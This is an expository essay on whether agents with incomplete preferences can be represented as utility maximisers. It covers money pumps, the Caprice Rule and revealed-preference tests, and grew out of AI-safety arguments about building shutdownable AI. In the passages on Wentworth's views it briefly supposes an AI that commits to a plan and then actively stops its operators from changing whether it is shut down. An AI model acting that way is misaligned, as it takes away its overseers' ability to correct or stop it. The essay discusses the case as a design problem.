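# When can one observed run of behaviour be explained by a utility function over outcomes?

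## Preferences with gaps, decision trees and rules for choosing

Decision theory usually describes an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. This description suits an agent that ranks any two outcomes or regards them as equal. Many people do not seem to be like that, and artificial agents may not be either. Can someone watching such an agent tell that it has no utility function? That depends on how much behaviour counts as evidence: the one course of action the agent took, its whole plan including the branches it never reached, or its choices in every problem it could face.

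A woman is choosing between teaching and carpentry. She has thought about it for months and prefers neither. Then the school raises its offer slightly. She would rather teach for more money than for less, but she still does not prefer teaching to carpentry. If she had valued the two careers exactly equally, the higher offer would have made her prefer teaching.

### Gaps and ties

The preferences here are over *outcomes*, meaning what the agent ends up with. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) defines the other preference relations in terms of "at least as preferred as". The agent *strictly prefers* X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. It is *indifferent* between them if each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a *preferential gap* between them if neither is. Preferences are complete when they contain no gaps.

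In a single choice between X and Y, indifference and a gap look the same, because in both cases the agent takes one option and could just as well pick it by coin toss. The small-improvement test distinguishes them. If the agent prefers neither option, and slightly improving one of them creates no preference, the agent has a gap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses "sweetening" for a prospect that is just like X except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about, and "souring" for one that is certainly worse in such a respect. Thornley's example of indifference is a choice between two pots with ten dollar bills in each, where adding a bill to one pot makes the agent prefer it. His example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg may well not create a preference.

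Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, apply the test to a more serious case. You can save either your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, and the government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. Saving your father therefore comes with a small bonus, but hardly anyone would treat it as decisive. They also give a trivial case, a choice between bowling and a picnic when the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. These examples can't rule out that people have a ranking they haven't yet found. But Bales and colleagues also argue that completeness requires preferences over infinitely many outcomes, and no finite agent can work all of those out and keep them consistent.

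The standard example has four outcomes. Let A be the teaching post, A+ the same post with the rise, B the carpentry job and B+ the same job with slightly better pay. The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and has a gap between each version of the teaching post and each version of the carpentry job.

No single utility function u can represent these preferences. The preference for A+ over A requires u(A+) > u(A), but if a gap counts as a tie, then u(A) = u(B) = u(A+), which is a contradiction. If u instead gives B a different number from A or A+, it implies a preference that the agent does not have. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, make this argument with pizza toppings. They also argue that if a finite set of outcomes contains no trio like A, A+ and B, and the strict preferences do not run in a circle, then "no preference" can be treated as a tie and a utility function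 exists.

The small-improvement test assumes that if A+ is better than A, and A is level with B, then A+ is better than B. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) doubts that rationality requires this when preferences are incomplete. In his example, a teacher with rough exam scores ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Applied to this teacher, the test would wrongly indicate a gap between Bob and Carol. Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of "at least as preferred as" that contains a strict preference. The problem does not arise when preferences are fully transitive, as those over A, A+, B and B+ are.

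A *completion* is a ranking of all the outcomes that keeps every strict preference the agent has and fills in the gaps. With A, A+ and B, there are five completions, because A+ must stay above A but B can go above A+, level with A+, between the two, level with A, or below A. Petersen (2023) lists the same five orderings for three options related in the same way, in the discussion under the post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Each ranking has a utility function. For example, the one with B between A and A+ could have u(A) = 0, u(B) = 1, u(A+) = 2. Completions do not always exist. Bradley cites Suzumura's result that a complete and transitive extension exists exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent. The agent itself holds none of the five rankings, but one can still describe it by the whole set. It prefers A+ to A because all five rank A+ above A, and it has a gap between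 A+ and B because the five do not all rank that pair the same way.

### A small tree

A *decision tree* is a diagram of the agent's choices, the chance events between them and the outcomes they lead to. Most of the dispute can be shown in one tree with two choice points and no chance events. The agent starts with A. At the first choice point it can keep A, and then it has no further choice, or swap A for B. If it swaps, at the second it can keep B or swap B for A+. In the career case, the woman has the teaching post, may leave it for carpentry, and may then return to the school at the higher salary. She cannot get the rise without leaving first.

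A *run* is the sequence of actions the agent takes. In this tree the agent can keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and finish with A+, so there are three runs. A *plan* specifies what the agent would do at every choice point, including those it never reaches, so there are four plans. Two of them begin with keeping A and differ only in what the agent would have done with B. These two plans produce the same run, so someone who watches the agent keep A cannot tell which one it had.

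The agent also has a *world model*, its beliefs about which tree it is in and how likely each chance event is. In the simplest case, it knows the tree exactly.

### Three rules for choosing

Preferences with gaps often do not single out one option, so a decision rule has to specify which options are *permitted*. The familiar rule is to choose an option at least as preferred as every other one available. It permits nothing when the agent chooses between A and B, because neither is at least as preferred as the other, and Bradley rejects it for that reason. A weaker rule permits every *maximal* option. An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. When offered A, A+ and B, the agent may take A+ or B, but not A, because it strictly prefers A+ to A.

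The tree presents the same outcomes in stages, and the weaker rule no longer rules out ending with A if the agent applies it to one stage at a time. When the choice is between A and B, both are maximal, so the agent may keep A. It then ends with A, although two swaps would have led to A+.

Wentworth and Lorell study an agent that follows a *veto rule*, swapping only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. They picture the agent as a committee of two people, John and David, who must share a pizza. Mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David, pepperoni 3 to John and 2 to David, and anchovy 1 to John and 3 to David. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better than either, so mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy correspond to A, A+ and B. If they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the swap because he would lose, even though David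 would gain. They keep the mushroom pizza and are never offered pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, so the veto rule leads to A in the tree.

Thornley answered in a comment under *Why Not Subagents?* with what he called the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's for agents with several probability functions. The rule represents the agent's preferences with a set of utility functions and applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent must not choose a sequence if the result of another available sequence ranks at least as high on every utility function in the set and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily or at random among the remaining sequences.

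In the tree, the rule uses one utility function for each of the five completions. The agent may not keep A, because swapping twice gives it A+, which ranks higher than A on all five functions. Swapping once gives it B, which ranks above A+ on some of the functions and below it on others, so neither B nor A+ excludes the other. The agent must therefore make the first swap but may choose whether to make the second, so it ends with B or A+.

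Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule in Petersen's post, gives the same two endings. It builds on Bradley's Strong Maximality, which removes every option the agent strictly disprefers to another, then every option the agent regards as equal to one already removed, and so on until no more can be removed. If preferences are transitive, exactly the maximal options remain. Petersen applies the rule to plans and adds that the agent may not follow a plan that was strictly worse than another at an earlier point. In the tree, the rule removes the plans that keep A because the agent strictly prefers the plan that leads to A+. The plans that lead to B and to A+ both remain.

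The condition about the past restricts the agent's choice in a tree where the second swap offers A−, a slightly worse version of A, instead of A+. Once the agent holds B, it has no preference between B and A−, so it could choose either if its past choices did not matter. But A− is worse than the A it gave up, so the condition requires it to keep B. Petersen's condition does not make the agent act against a strict preference here, because it only rules out one of two options between which the agent has no preference.

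These rules differ in how far ahead the agent looks. A *myopic* agent compares only the options directly in front of it, such as A and B; the veto rule is myopic. A *far-sighted* agent considers where each step can lead, and may reconsider at every choice point. In *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen introduced in 1990, the agent settles on a plan at the start and carries it out without reconsidering, even if at some step it would prefer to do something else.

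Looking ahead helps only if the agent has some idea of what is coming. Wentworth objected to the Caprice Rule on this point: when the pizza-sharers are offered anchovy, they do not yet know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for it, and small trees with known offers are a poor model of the world. Thornley replied that the agent can include a chance event in its tree. Suppose the offer of A+ follows the first swap with probability one half, and the agent would then accept it with probability p. Swapping A for B is then a gamble that yields A+ with probability p/2 and B with probability 1 − p/2, and the agent compares this gamble with A. This reply works only for offers the agent has thought of. Petersen concedes that an agent who believes the tree ends at B may keep A and later regret it. But an agent with complete preferences that ranked A and B as equal could make the same mistake,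 so he attributes it to the agent's ignorance rather than to the gap in its preferences.

### Where the question came from

The technical question grew out of an argument about advanced artificial intelligence. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, including completeness. Writers on AI safety often added that an agent who violates the axioms will pursue dominated strategies, which leave it avoidably worse off by its own standards. They concluded that a capable agent would come to look like a utility maximiser.

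In the case of the completeness axiom, the support for that claim comes from *money-pump arguments*, which describe a series of trades that leaves the agent with a loss it could foresee. Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997, and Gustafsson later developed it. In the tree with A−, the agent may swap A for B and then B for A−, because it has no preference between the options in either swap, and it ends up with something worse than it started with. Bales and colleagues describe a version that repeats, in which the agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to turn B into B+, and swaps B+ for A, so that it holds A again but has ten cents less.

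In a reply posted on 20 February 2023, Thornley pointed out that the agent's preferences never force it into the bad trade, and that it can protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. He also argued that this policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A and then faces B and C, and B is worse than A, so the policy leaves only C. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw that both options would be worse than A would have kept A.

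Wentworth and Lorell had replied by June 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences has reason to commit in advance to more complete ones. On 30 August 2023, Petersen posted proofs that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies, with or without uncertainty. The participants cared about the answer because Thornley hoped to use gaps to build an AI that lets people shut it down.

By then the dispute had moved from whether agents with gaps in their preferences lose out to whether they behave any differently from utility maximisers. In the comments under Petersen's post, Wentworth described Petersen's agent as one that picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Another forum commenter, in an exchange with Thornley, proposed testing this by asking whether some utility function over outcomes could have produced a single observed sequence of actions.

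## The view that one run is the test

For the commenter who argued with Thornley, the test is whether an observer who has seen a single sequence of actions, and who knows the agent's world model, can construct a utility function over outcomes that could have produced that sequence. The woman in the career example leaves the school, becomes a carpenter and turns down the chance to return on the higher salary. Someone who ranked carpentry above both versions of the teaching post would have done the same, so the commenter considers the two people behaviourally indistinguishable.

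A utility function *rationalises* a run if, given the agent's world model, nothing else the agent could have done had a higher expected utility. *Single-run equivalence* holds for an agent if, for each of its runs, some utility function rationalises that run. The function may differ between runs.

The test holds the world model fixed because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen says that an observer who sees only a choice has one equation in two unknowns. If the observer could also assume any beliefs for the agent, almost any preferences would fit the choice. For example, a woman who stays at the school might love carpentry but believe the workshop is about to burn down.

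### Why one run might be enough

An agent affects the world through what it does in its one actual history. If the woman becomes a carpenter, the school loses a teacher and the workshop gains a worker, whether she ranked carpentry first or tossed a coin. The other options she would have accepted affect neither. So someone who cares about an agent because of its effects has a reason to look at what it does and ignore what else its decision rule would have allowed.

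Wentworth takes this view in reply to Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Following Richard Bradley, the paper separates the options an agent's preferences permit, those they require and the one the agent chooses. Wentworth answers that for getting an AI to accept shutdown, he doesn't think he cares about the difference between "required" and "chosen". He imagines an AI that is permitted two plans, one in which someone presses the shutdown button and one in which nobody does. It picks one when its operators switch it on, and then actively stops them from changing the result. It doesn't help the operators that both plans were permissible at the start.

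The test also fits the claim that started the dispute, that capable agents would come to *look like* utility maximisers. An agent can look like one without storing or consulting a utility function. If every run of an agent with gaps in its preferences could have come from a utility maximiser, then on this view the claim was right about everything that anyone will observe. Another participant in the discussion under Petersen's post concluded that if one can always explain the agent's decisions afterwards as those of an agent with complete preferences, the designers might as well build that agent.

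### Two results for trees without chance events

When a tree has no chance events and the agent knows the tree, each run leads to one outcome that the agent could foresee. A utility function then rationalises a run exactly when no reachable outcome has a higher utility than the one the agent reached.

If there are no restrictions on the function, every run passes. Give the outcome that the agent reached utility 1 and every other outcome utility 0. Nothing scores higher than 1, so the run was optimal. (Giving every outcome the same number would also work, but then every run would be optimal. With 1 and 0, the outcome the agent reached is the only best one.)

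This test is too easy to pass. Suppose the woman keeps her teaching post at the old salary (A), although she knows that she could leave, come back and get the rise (A+). A function that gives A utility 1 and both B and A+ utility 0 explains her run, but it also implies that she would rather do the same job for less money. She wouldn't, so an observer who knows that should reject the function.

Suppose the observer knows the agent's strict preferences, and the function must assign a higher number to one outcome than to another whenever the agent strictly prefers it. Suppose also that there are finitely many outcomes and that the strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycle. Then some such function rationalises a run exactly when the run's outcome is maximal among the reachable outcomes, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no other reachable outcome to it.

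Suppose the agent ended with x but could have reached y, which it strictly prefers. Every utility function that respects its preferences gives y a higher utility than x. No such function rationalises the run, because x does not have the highest utility among the outcomes the agent could have reached.

For the other direction, suppose x is maximal among the reachable outcomes. To the agent's strict preferences, we add comparisons that place x above every other reachable outcome. This could fail only if the new comparisons create a cycle, which would place some outcome above itself.

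Suppose there were a cycle. The original preferences contain none, so the cycle must use at least one new comparison, which places x above some reachable outcome y. Every step from y until the cycle first returns to x is one of the agent's original preferences, because new comparisons start only at x. By transitivity, the agent strictly prefers y to x. This is impossible because x is maximal among the reachable outcomes.

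Since there is no cycle, the observer can put all the outcomes in order. At least one outcome is not above any other, because otherwise one could keep moving down forever, which is impossible with finitely many outcomes and no cycle. The observer gives that outcome the number 0 and sets it aside. Some remaining outcome is then not above any other remaining one, and it gets 1. Repeating this step until every outcome has a number produces a utility function that respects all the agent's strict preferences and gives x a higher number than any other reachable outcome, so it rationalises the run.

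In the small tree, the woman can end with A, B or A+, and her only strict preference is for A+ over A. If she ends with B, the utilities 2 for B, 1 for A+ and 0 for A rationalise her run. If she ends with A+, the utilities 2 for A+, 1 for B and 0 for A do so. If she ends with A, a utility function that rationalises her run would have to give A at least as high a utility as A+, and no function that respects her preferences does that.

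Of the five completions of her preferences, B is a best outcome in two: one ranks B above A+, and the other ranks them equally. A+ is a best outcome in four, including the one with the tie, and A is a best outcome in none. If the observer sees her settle in the workshop, two of the five rankings still fit, and only one of those makes carpentry strictly best.

The result needs a correction if the utility function must also give equal numbers to outcomes the agent regards as equal, and these ties are not fully transitive. In the example of the teacher with rough exam scores, Carol is maximal because the teacher ranks nobody strictly above her, but a utility function that keeps her tie with Bob must put her below Ann. Strong Maximality correctly removes Carol along with Bob. Ordinary maximality is enough for the careers example, because it involves no ties.

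### Which runs fail

When the agent's strict preferences are known, a run fails the test only if the agent ends with one outcome when it could foreseeably have had another that it strictly prefers. In a tree without chance events, this is the same as following a dominated strategy. So if an agent with gaps avoids dominated strategies in these trees, it also passes the single-run test.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that when an agent knows the tree and there are no chance events, following Dynamic Strong Maximality lets it reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. This holds even if the agent makes no commitments and can change its plan after looking ahead again at each choice point. If its preferences are transitive, the strongly maximal outcomes are just the maximal ones, so for each run there is a utility function that respects the agent's preferences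 and explains the run. An observer who sees only one run in such a tree therefore can't tell that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

The pizza-sharers who follow the veto rule, by contrast, end with mushroom even if they know that anchovy can lead to pepperoni, which both prefer. No far-sighted utility maximiser who shares that preference and knows the tree would have acted as they did.

Even this run doesn't prove that the agent's preferences have a gap. Suppose an agent has complete preferences, ranking A+ first, A second and B third, but compares only the options directly in front of it. It keeps A because it prefers A to B, and never gets the chance to take A+. A far-sighted agent with the same ranking would also keep A if it believed that the tree ended at B. The observer can rule out this second explanation only by knowing what the agent believed about later offers.

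Thornley gave a sequence of choices that he thought no agent with complete preferences would make. The agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. If each trade reveals a preference or a tie, the first two show that the agent values A and B equally, so it should then trade A for B+, which is better than B.

The commenter replied that the trades need not reveal this. Suppose the agent knew all three offers in advance. It could finish with A, B or B+, and it finished with A. Utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B+ and 0 for B match its preference for B+ over B and make A the best outcome. The agent could have kept A without trading, but a utility maximiser need not take the shortest route to its best outcome. This defence works because the trades were free. If each had cost ten cents, the agent would have finished with A and twenty cents less than if it had kept A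 throughout. Its run would then have failed the test, assuming it prefers more money to less.

### The Caprice Rule as choosing a plan

The commenter reached this position after making a mistake about the Caprice Rule. When the agent knows which swaps are coming, the rule never lets it keep A in a tree where two swaps lead to A+. The commenter had thought the rule sometimes did, and on that assumption had built a money pump in which the agent would pay, before trading began, to fill in the gap between A and B. Since the rule already prevents the agent from keeping A, the agent would gain nothing by paying.

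The commenter then described the Caprice Rule more simply, as resolute choice of a maximal plan, but was only about 80 percent confident in this new understanding. On this reading, the agent first ranks its plans by its preferences over outcomes, which leaves some pairs of plans unranked. If several plans are maximal, it picks one of them at random. It then carries out that plan without further consideration.

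In the career tree, only the plans ending in carpentry and in the better-paid post are maximal. The woman tosses a coin between them and follows the chosen plan. From then on, she acts just like someone who had ranked that plan's outcome first all along.

This reading also accounts for the tree in which the second swap offers A− instead of A+. Ending with A− is worse than keeping A, so the agent rules out that plan and tosses a coin between keeping A and ending with B. If the coin lands on B, the agent swaps once and refuses the second trade. It needs no separate rule about options it gave up earlier, because taking A− was never part of its plan. Utilities of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for A− explain the run. The commenter also concluded that such an agent would have no reason to change its preferences, since it is already immune to money pumps.

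The rule does not fix when the woman tosses the coin. She could leave the school undecided about returning and toss it only when the school calls with its offer. On the commenter's reading, she tosses it before she hands in her notice. She can reach the same two outcomes either way, and if the coin lands the same way, the rest of her run is the same too. Someone who judges agents only by single runs therefore has no reason to care about the timing.

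### One run and one plan

The commenter describes whole plans, but the test covers only the part of a plan that the agent carries out. An agent satisfies *single-plan equivalence* if, for each tree, there is some utility function under which no other plan had a higher expected utility at the start than the agent's whole plan. Without chance events, this condition is no stronger than the test, because each plan leads to a single outcome and is optimal exactly when the run it produces is optimal.

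The two can differ when there are chance events. Suppose a fair coin decides which offer the woman gets. On heads she chooses between A and B, and on tails between A+ and B. She plans to take A on heads and B on tails.

If the coin lands heads, the observer sees her take A when she could have had B, which fits utilities of 2 for A+, 1 for A and 0 for B. If it lands tails, the observer sees her take B when she could have had A+, which fits utilities of 2 for B, 1 for A+ and 0 for A. So each of her possible runs passes the test. But no single utility function fits both her whole plan and her preference for A+ over A. Her choice on heads requires A to have at least as high a utility as B, and her choice on tails requires B to have at least as high a utility as A+, so A would need at least as high a utility as A+.

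The Caprice Rule forbids this plan. If she took B on heads and A+ on tails instead, she would keep her even chance of B and have an even chance of A+ rather than A, which is better on all five of her utility functions. So the example shows that single-run equivalence is weaker than single-plan equivalence, but it does not show an agent that follows the Caprice Rule and meets only the weaker condition. Whether such agents can fail the plan test depends on how they compare gambles.

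### How easy it is to pass

Petersen accepts that one can always look back at a decision and find ways to rationalise it, but he denies that this shows much about the agent. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* illustrates the point with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up and can describe it as preferring hay. But the mule could just as well have set off for the water, and the observer would then have described it as preferring water. The observer can't tell from the direction the mule took whether the other direction was also permissible.

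Preference and permission may differ in other ways too. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley starts from a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari that you find impossible to compare, and argues that the relation between preferring an option and being permitted to choose it is more subtle than people usually assume. A single run shows only what the agent chose, not which other options it was permitted to choose.

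A utility function that fits the run also does not show how the agent made its decision. The woman who tossed a coin and the woman who ranked carpentry first both became carpenters, but they used different procedures. In August 2026 a participant in the discussion of Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* made this point about arguments that an agent must behave as if it had a certain prior and utility function, noting that they do not specify the procedure the agent has to use.

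If the utility function doesn't have to respect known preferences, even an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, passes the test. In a finite tree the agent has to stop somewhere, and we can assign the highest utility to whatever it stopped with. The commenter accepted a similar point, that an agent with circular preferences seems representable as a utility maximiser once it has settled on a plan in advance. They thought this was important but weren't sure what to make of it.

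Requiring the function to respect known strict preferences excludes this agent, since no utility function can respect cyclic preferences. But the requirement is weakest for agents with the most gaps in their preferences. An agent that ranks every outcome without ties passes only if it gets its favourite of the outcomes it could have reached. The woman in the small tree has one strict preference and passes with two of the three outcomes. If she did not care about the rise either, she would pass with all three, because an agent with no strict preferences passes whatever it does.

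## The view that the test is what the agent would choose in every decision problem

Thornley thinks that one sequence of choices is not enough to compare two agents. On this view, a preference is a disposition. Someone who prefers tea to coffee would take tea whenever she could have either, and this is true of her even on a day when nobody offers her a drink. In his reply to the commenter, Thornley pairs "prefer" with "reliably choose", and "lack any preference between" with "stochastically choose between".

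On this view, two agents behave alike only if they would choose alike from every set of options. The woman who tossed a coin and the woman who ranked carpentry first have done the same things so far, but by this test they already differed when they both handed in their notice. If each faced the original choice again, the woman who ranked carpentry first would go to the workshop, while the woman who tossed a coin might well stay at the school.

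Thornley adds that the comparison has to hold the objects of preference fixed. He has in mind an agent with circular preferences that makes a plan and sticks to it. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would still prefer A− to B. It starts with A and knows that it can swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. Making all three swaps would leave it with A− when it could have kept A, so it plans to stop at B and refuses A− at the last step. If someone offers it only B and A−, with no earlier trades, it takes A−. To explain both choices, a utility function over these outcomes would have to rank B above A− and A− above B. A single run that ends at B would not reveal this conflict.

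### Permitted, mandatory and chosen

Economists call a set of available options a *menu*. A *choice function* C takes each menu M and returns C(M), the options in M that the agent could choose. C(M) may contain several options, although the agent will take only one. Bradley points out that "could" can be read normatively, so that C(M) contains whatever the agent's preferences permit, or descriptively, so that it contains whatever the agent might in fact pick. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, quotes the economist David Kreps's description of C(M) as a list of every option that the consumer would be happy with.

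*Full equivalence* holds when a single utility function u gives the right answer on all menus. In the simplest case, where the options are outcomes that the agent can have for certain, this means that for every menu M

C(M) = {x in M : u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in M}.

The utility function must permit exactly the options the agent would choose in each decision problem. A function that gave every outcome the same number would fail, because it would permit A when A+ is also available, and the agent never chooses A then.

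If the agent may choose any maximal option, the standard example gives the following choice function on the menus made from A, A+ and B.

| Menu | Permitted | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A, B | A, B | neither |
| A+, B | A+, B | neither |
| A, A+, B | A+, B | none |

The last column comes from a distinction that Petersen took from Bradley. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls an option permissible if it belongs to the choice set, and mandatory if it is the set's only member. Which option the agent actually chooses is a further fact that the table doesn't contain.

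Bradley illustrates the difference with someone who takes a banana when she could have had an apple. Her choice shows that her preferences allowed the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple. He concludes that preferences can usually explain why a person did not choose certain options, but not why she chose a particular one from those that remained. That may depend on how the options were presented, which one caught her eye, or what the people around her expect. He also rejects the inference, common in economics, that a person's preferences are complete because she always chooses something when she has to. She would also choose something if her preferences permitted several options and she simply took one.

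Full equivalence compares what agents are permitted to choose. The two carpenters both chose carpentry, but it was mandatory for one and only permitted for the other.

### A pattern that no ranking fits

Thornley's example of behaviour that no utility maximiser would show uses three of these menus. The agent reliably chooses A+ over A, but when offered A and B, or A+ and B, it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

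Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A. It takes A when offered A and B, and in a separate problem it takes B when offered A+ and B. A utility function that explains both choices must have u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(A+), so u(A) ≥ u(A+). But the agent's preference for A+ over A requires u(A+) > u(A). No complete and transitive ranking, even one with ties, fits both choices and this preference.

The other three combinations each fit a ranking. If the agent takes A and then A+, it could rank A+ first, A second and B third. If it takes B and then A+, it could rank B between A+ and A. If it takes B both times, it could rank B first. So if the agent makes each choice by an independent toss of a fair coin, the combination that fits no ranking has a one in four chance of turning up in each trial. The chance that it never turns up in ten trials is (3/4)^10, or about 6 per cent.

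That figure is based only on comparing the two choices within each trial. An observer who wants one utility function for all ten trials can also compare choices across trials, such as the third and the seventh. The choices then conflict if the agent has taken A from the first menu at least once and B from the second at least once. The agent avoids a conflict only if its ten tosses for the first menu never select A or its ten tosses for the second never select B, which has a probability of about 1 in 500.

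The calculation assumes that the agent treats each problem separately. An agent that foresaw both choices as parts of one decision tree, and would keep both results, would avoid ending up with A and B, because it could have B and A+ instead. An agent that carried over its policy of never taking anything worse than an option it had refused also could not take A over B after turning down A+ for B.

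The commenter had explained away, as a single run, a sequence in which the agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. If these are three separate problems, no utility function that ranks B+ above B can explain the choices. The first choice requires u(B) ≥ u(A) and the third requires u(A) ≥ u(B+), so B would have to be at least as good as B+. The contradiction doesn't depend on the middle trade, which only returns A to the agent so that someone can offer it B+ in exchange.

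### One function for each run, or one for all

The commenter asked Petersen for a decision tree in which an agent with gaps in its preferences could not be represented as having complete preferences. Petersen first answered with two option sets instead of a tree. The first set is A+, A and B. The agent does not pick A, and it has no preference between A+ and B. An observer can match this with a complete ranking that treats A+ and B as equal and puts A below them.

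Then the agent faces A+, B and B+. The observer's ranking puts B+ above B and B level with A+. This places B+ above A+, so the ranking predicts that the agent will certainly take B+. But the agent might just as well take A+, because it does not prefer the B-type outcomes to the A-type ones. The description with gaps correctly describes what the agent might choose from both sets.

No complete ranking gives the right permitted options in both sets. Putting B above A+ wrongly makes B mandatory in the first set, and putting A+ above B wrongly makes A+ mandatory there. Only a tie gives the right permitted options in the first set, and the tie fails on the second. The same problem can arise when an observer sees only one choice from each set. If the agent takes B from the first set and A+ from the second, then B must be at least as good as A+ and A+ at least as good as B+, which contradicts the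 preference for B+ over B.

This is consistent with the result about single runs. For each of these choices, there is a utility function that respects the agent's strict preferences and explains the choice, but it doesn't follow that one function explains them all.

The order of these two phrases also matters for the suggestion that, if complete preferences can always explain an agent's decisions afterwards, designers might as well build the agent with those preferences. An observer can choose the function to suit a run that has already happened, but designers would have to choose it without knowing which run it should match. If they rank B first and the original agent would have settled on A+, their agent will behave differently. Even if they guess right, their agent will take B again the next time it meets the same menu, while the original might not.

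Wentworth's own account of what he wants from an AI also involves many choices. Later in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he described an AI that won't spend resources to cause or prevent a press of its shutdown button, but will spend them on better results whether or not the button is pressed. If it does this for enough different pairs of results, he argued, one can't assign it preferences without including a gap. He still wanted to judge the AI by the preferences it reveals, and he doubted that Petersen's agent would keep such a gap.

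### Consistency in the theory of choice

Economists have long tested preferences by comparing choices. When Paul Samuelson founded revealed preference theory in 1938, he proposed what economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the other basket when she could afford the first. A single purchase can't violate the axiom, because the axiom compares two purchases.

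In 1966 Marcel Richter gave a condition that works for any collection of menus, so the observer doesn't need to have seen every menu. An option x is revealed at least as good as y if the agent could choose x from a menu that contains y, and these comparisons can be linked into chains. Richter's condition is that if a chain leads from x down to y, and the agent could choose y from a menu that also contains x, then it could choose x from that menu too. Some complete and transitive ranking produces the choices exactly when this condition holds.

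Thornley's pattern violates Richter's condition. The agent could choose A when offered A and B, and B when offered B and A+, so a chain leads from A through B to A+. It could also choose A+ when offered A and A+. Richter's condition then requires that it could choose A from that menu too, but it never does.

Amartya Sen divided the requirement into two parts, which Bradley calls Set Contraction and Set Expansion. Under Set Contraction, if the agent could choose an option from a menu, it could still choose that option after others are removed. Agents with gaps who choose maximal options satisfy this. Under Set Expansion, if the agent could choose either of two options from a menu, then after the menu grows, both are still permitted or neither is. Gaps can break this. Suppose the agent could choose either A or B from a menu of the two. If A+ is added, which the agent prefers to A but not to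 B, then B is still permitted but A is not. Bradley gives an example with the same structure and thinks the violation is appropriate, since the new option is better than one of the old ones but gives no reason to reject the other.

If the usual conditions are too strong for such agents, their choices may still satisfy a weaker one. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that preferences revealed by choice need not be complete, and build a theory of choice on a weaker version of the weak axiom.

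For choice functions, the weak axiom requires an option on a menu to be permitted if it is revealed at least as good as *some* permitted option there. Eliaz and Ok require this only if the comparison holds with *every* permitted option. They call the comparison "non-inferiority" because it now shows only that one option is not worse than another. Suppose the agent permits A when the menu is A and B, but permits only A+ and B when the menu is A, A+ and B. The first choice reveals that A is not inferior to B, so the weak axiom requires the agent to permit A on the larger menu too, and the agent violates it. The weaker condition doesn't require this, because the agent never chooses A when A+ is available, and so A is not revealed non-inferior to A+. For finite sets of outcomes, a choice function that permits at least one option on every menu satisfies the weaker condition exactly when some transitive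 preference relation, complete or incomplete, makes the permitted options on each menu the maximal ones.

Their theory also uses choices alone to distinguish a gap in the agent's preferences from a tie. Suppose the agent could choose either x or y when offered only those two. It is indifferent between them if replacing one with the other never changes how it chooses from a menu, and indecisive if the replacement sometimes does. In the standard example, the agent could choose either A or B when offered only those two. It could not choose A from a menu of A and A+, but it could choose B from a menu of B and A+, so it is indecisive between A and B. This is the small-improvement test again, except that the observer no longer has to ask the agent what it prefers.

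Sometimes no menu distinguishes a gap from a tie. If A and B were the only outcomes, either would give the same choice function. Eliaz and Ok therefore consider only *regular* preferences, in which every gap makes a difference on some menu. In the two-outcome case, they would describe the agent as indifferent. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) clarifies that regular preferences can explain every choice function that transitive preferences with gaps can, so the restriction only affects which preferences are used in the explanation.

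Preferences are harder to infer from choices when they may be incomplete. Danan notes in *Dissertation Abstract* that if one assumes completeness, as the traditional theory does, one can infer preferences from choices between pairs, apart from the familiar problem of ties. Without that assumption, choosing x over y may mean only that x was not worse than y.

### Choices that nobody makes

Full equivalence covers every menu, and an agent faces very few of them. Four outcomes give eleven menus with at least two options, and twenty outcomes give more than a million. The woman in the career example chooses between the school and the workshop only once, so the claim that she could have gone the other way is about a choice she did not make. If a similar choice comes up ten years later, she will have a trade and will remember what she decided before, so it is hard to say that she faces the same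 menu.

Part of this problem is practical. An experimenter can let people pick several items from each menu, as Gerasimou did, and someone with access to a computer program can restart it from the same state and offer it something different. Petersen observes that evidence can show that there is a gap, show that there is none, or leave the question open. The woman's one decision leaves it open, but more decisions might settle it.

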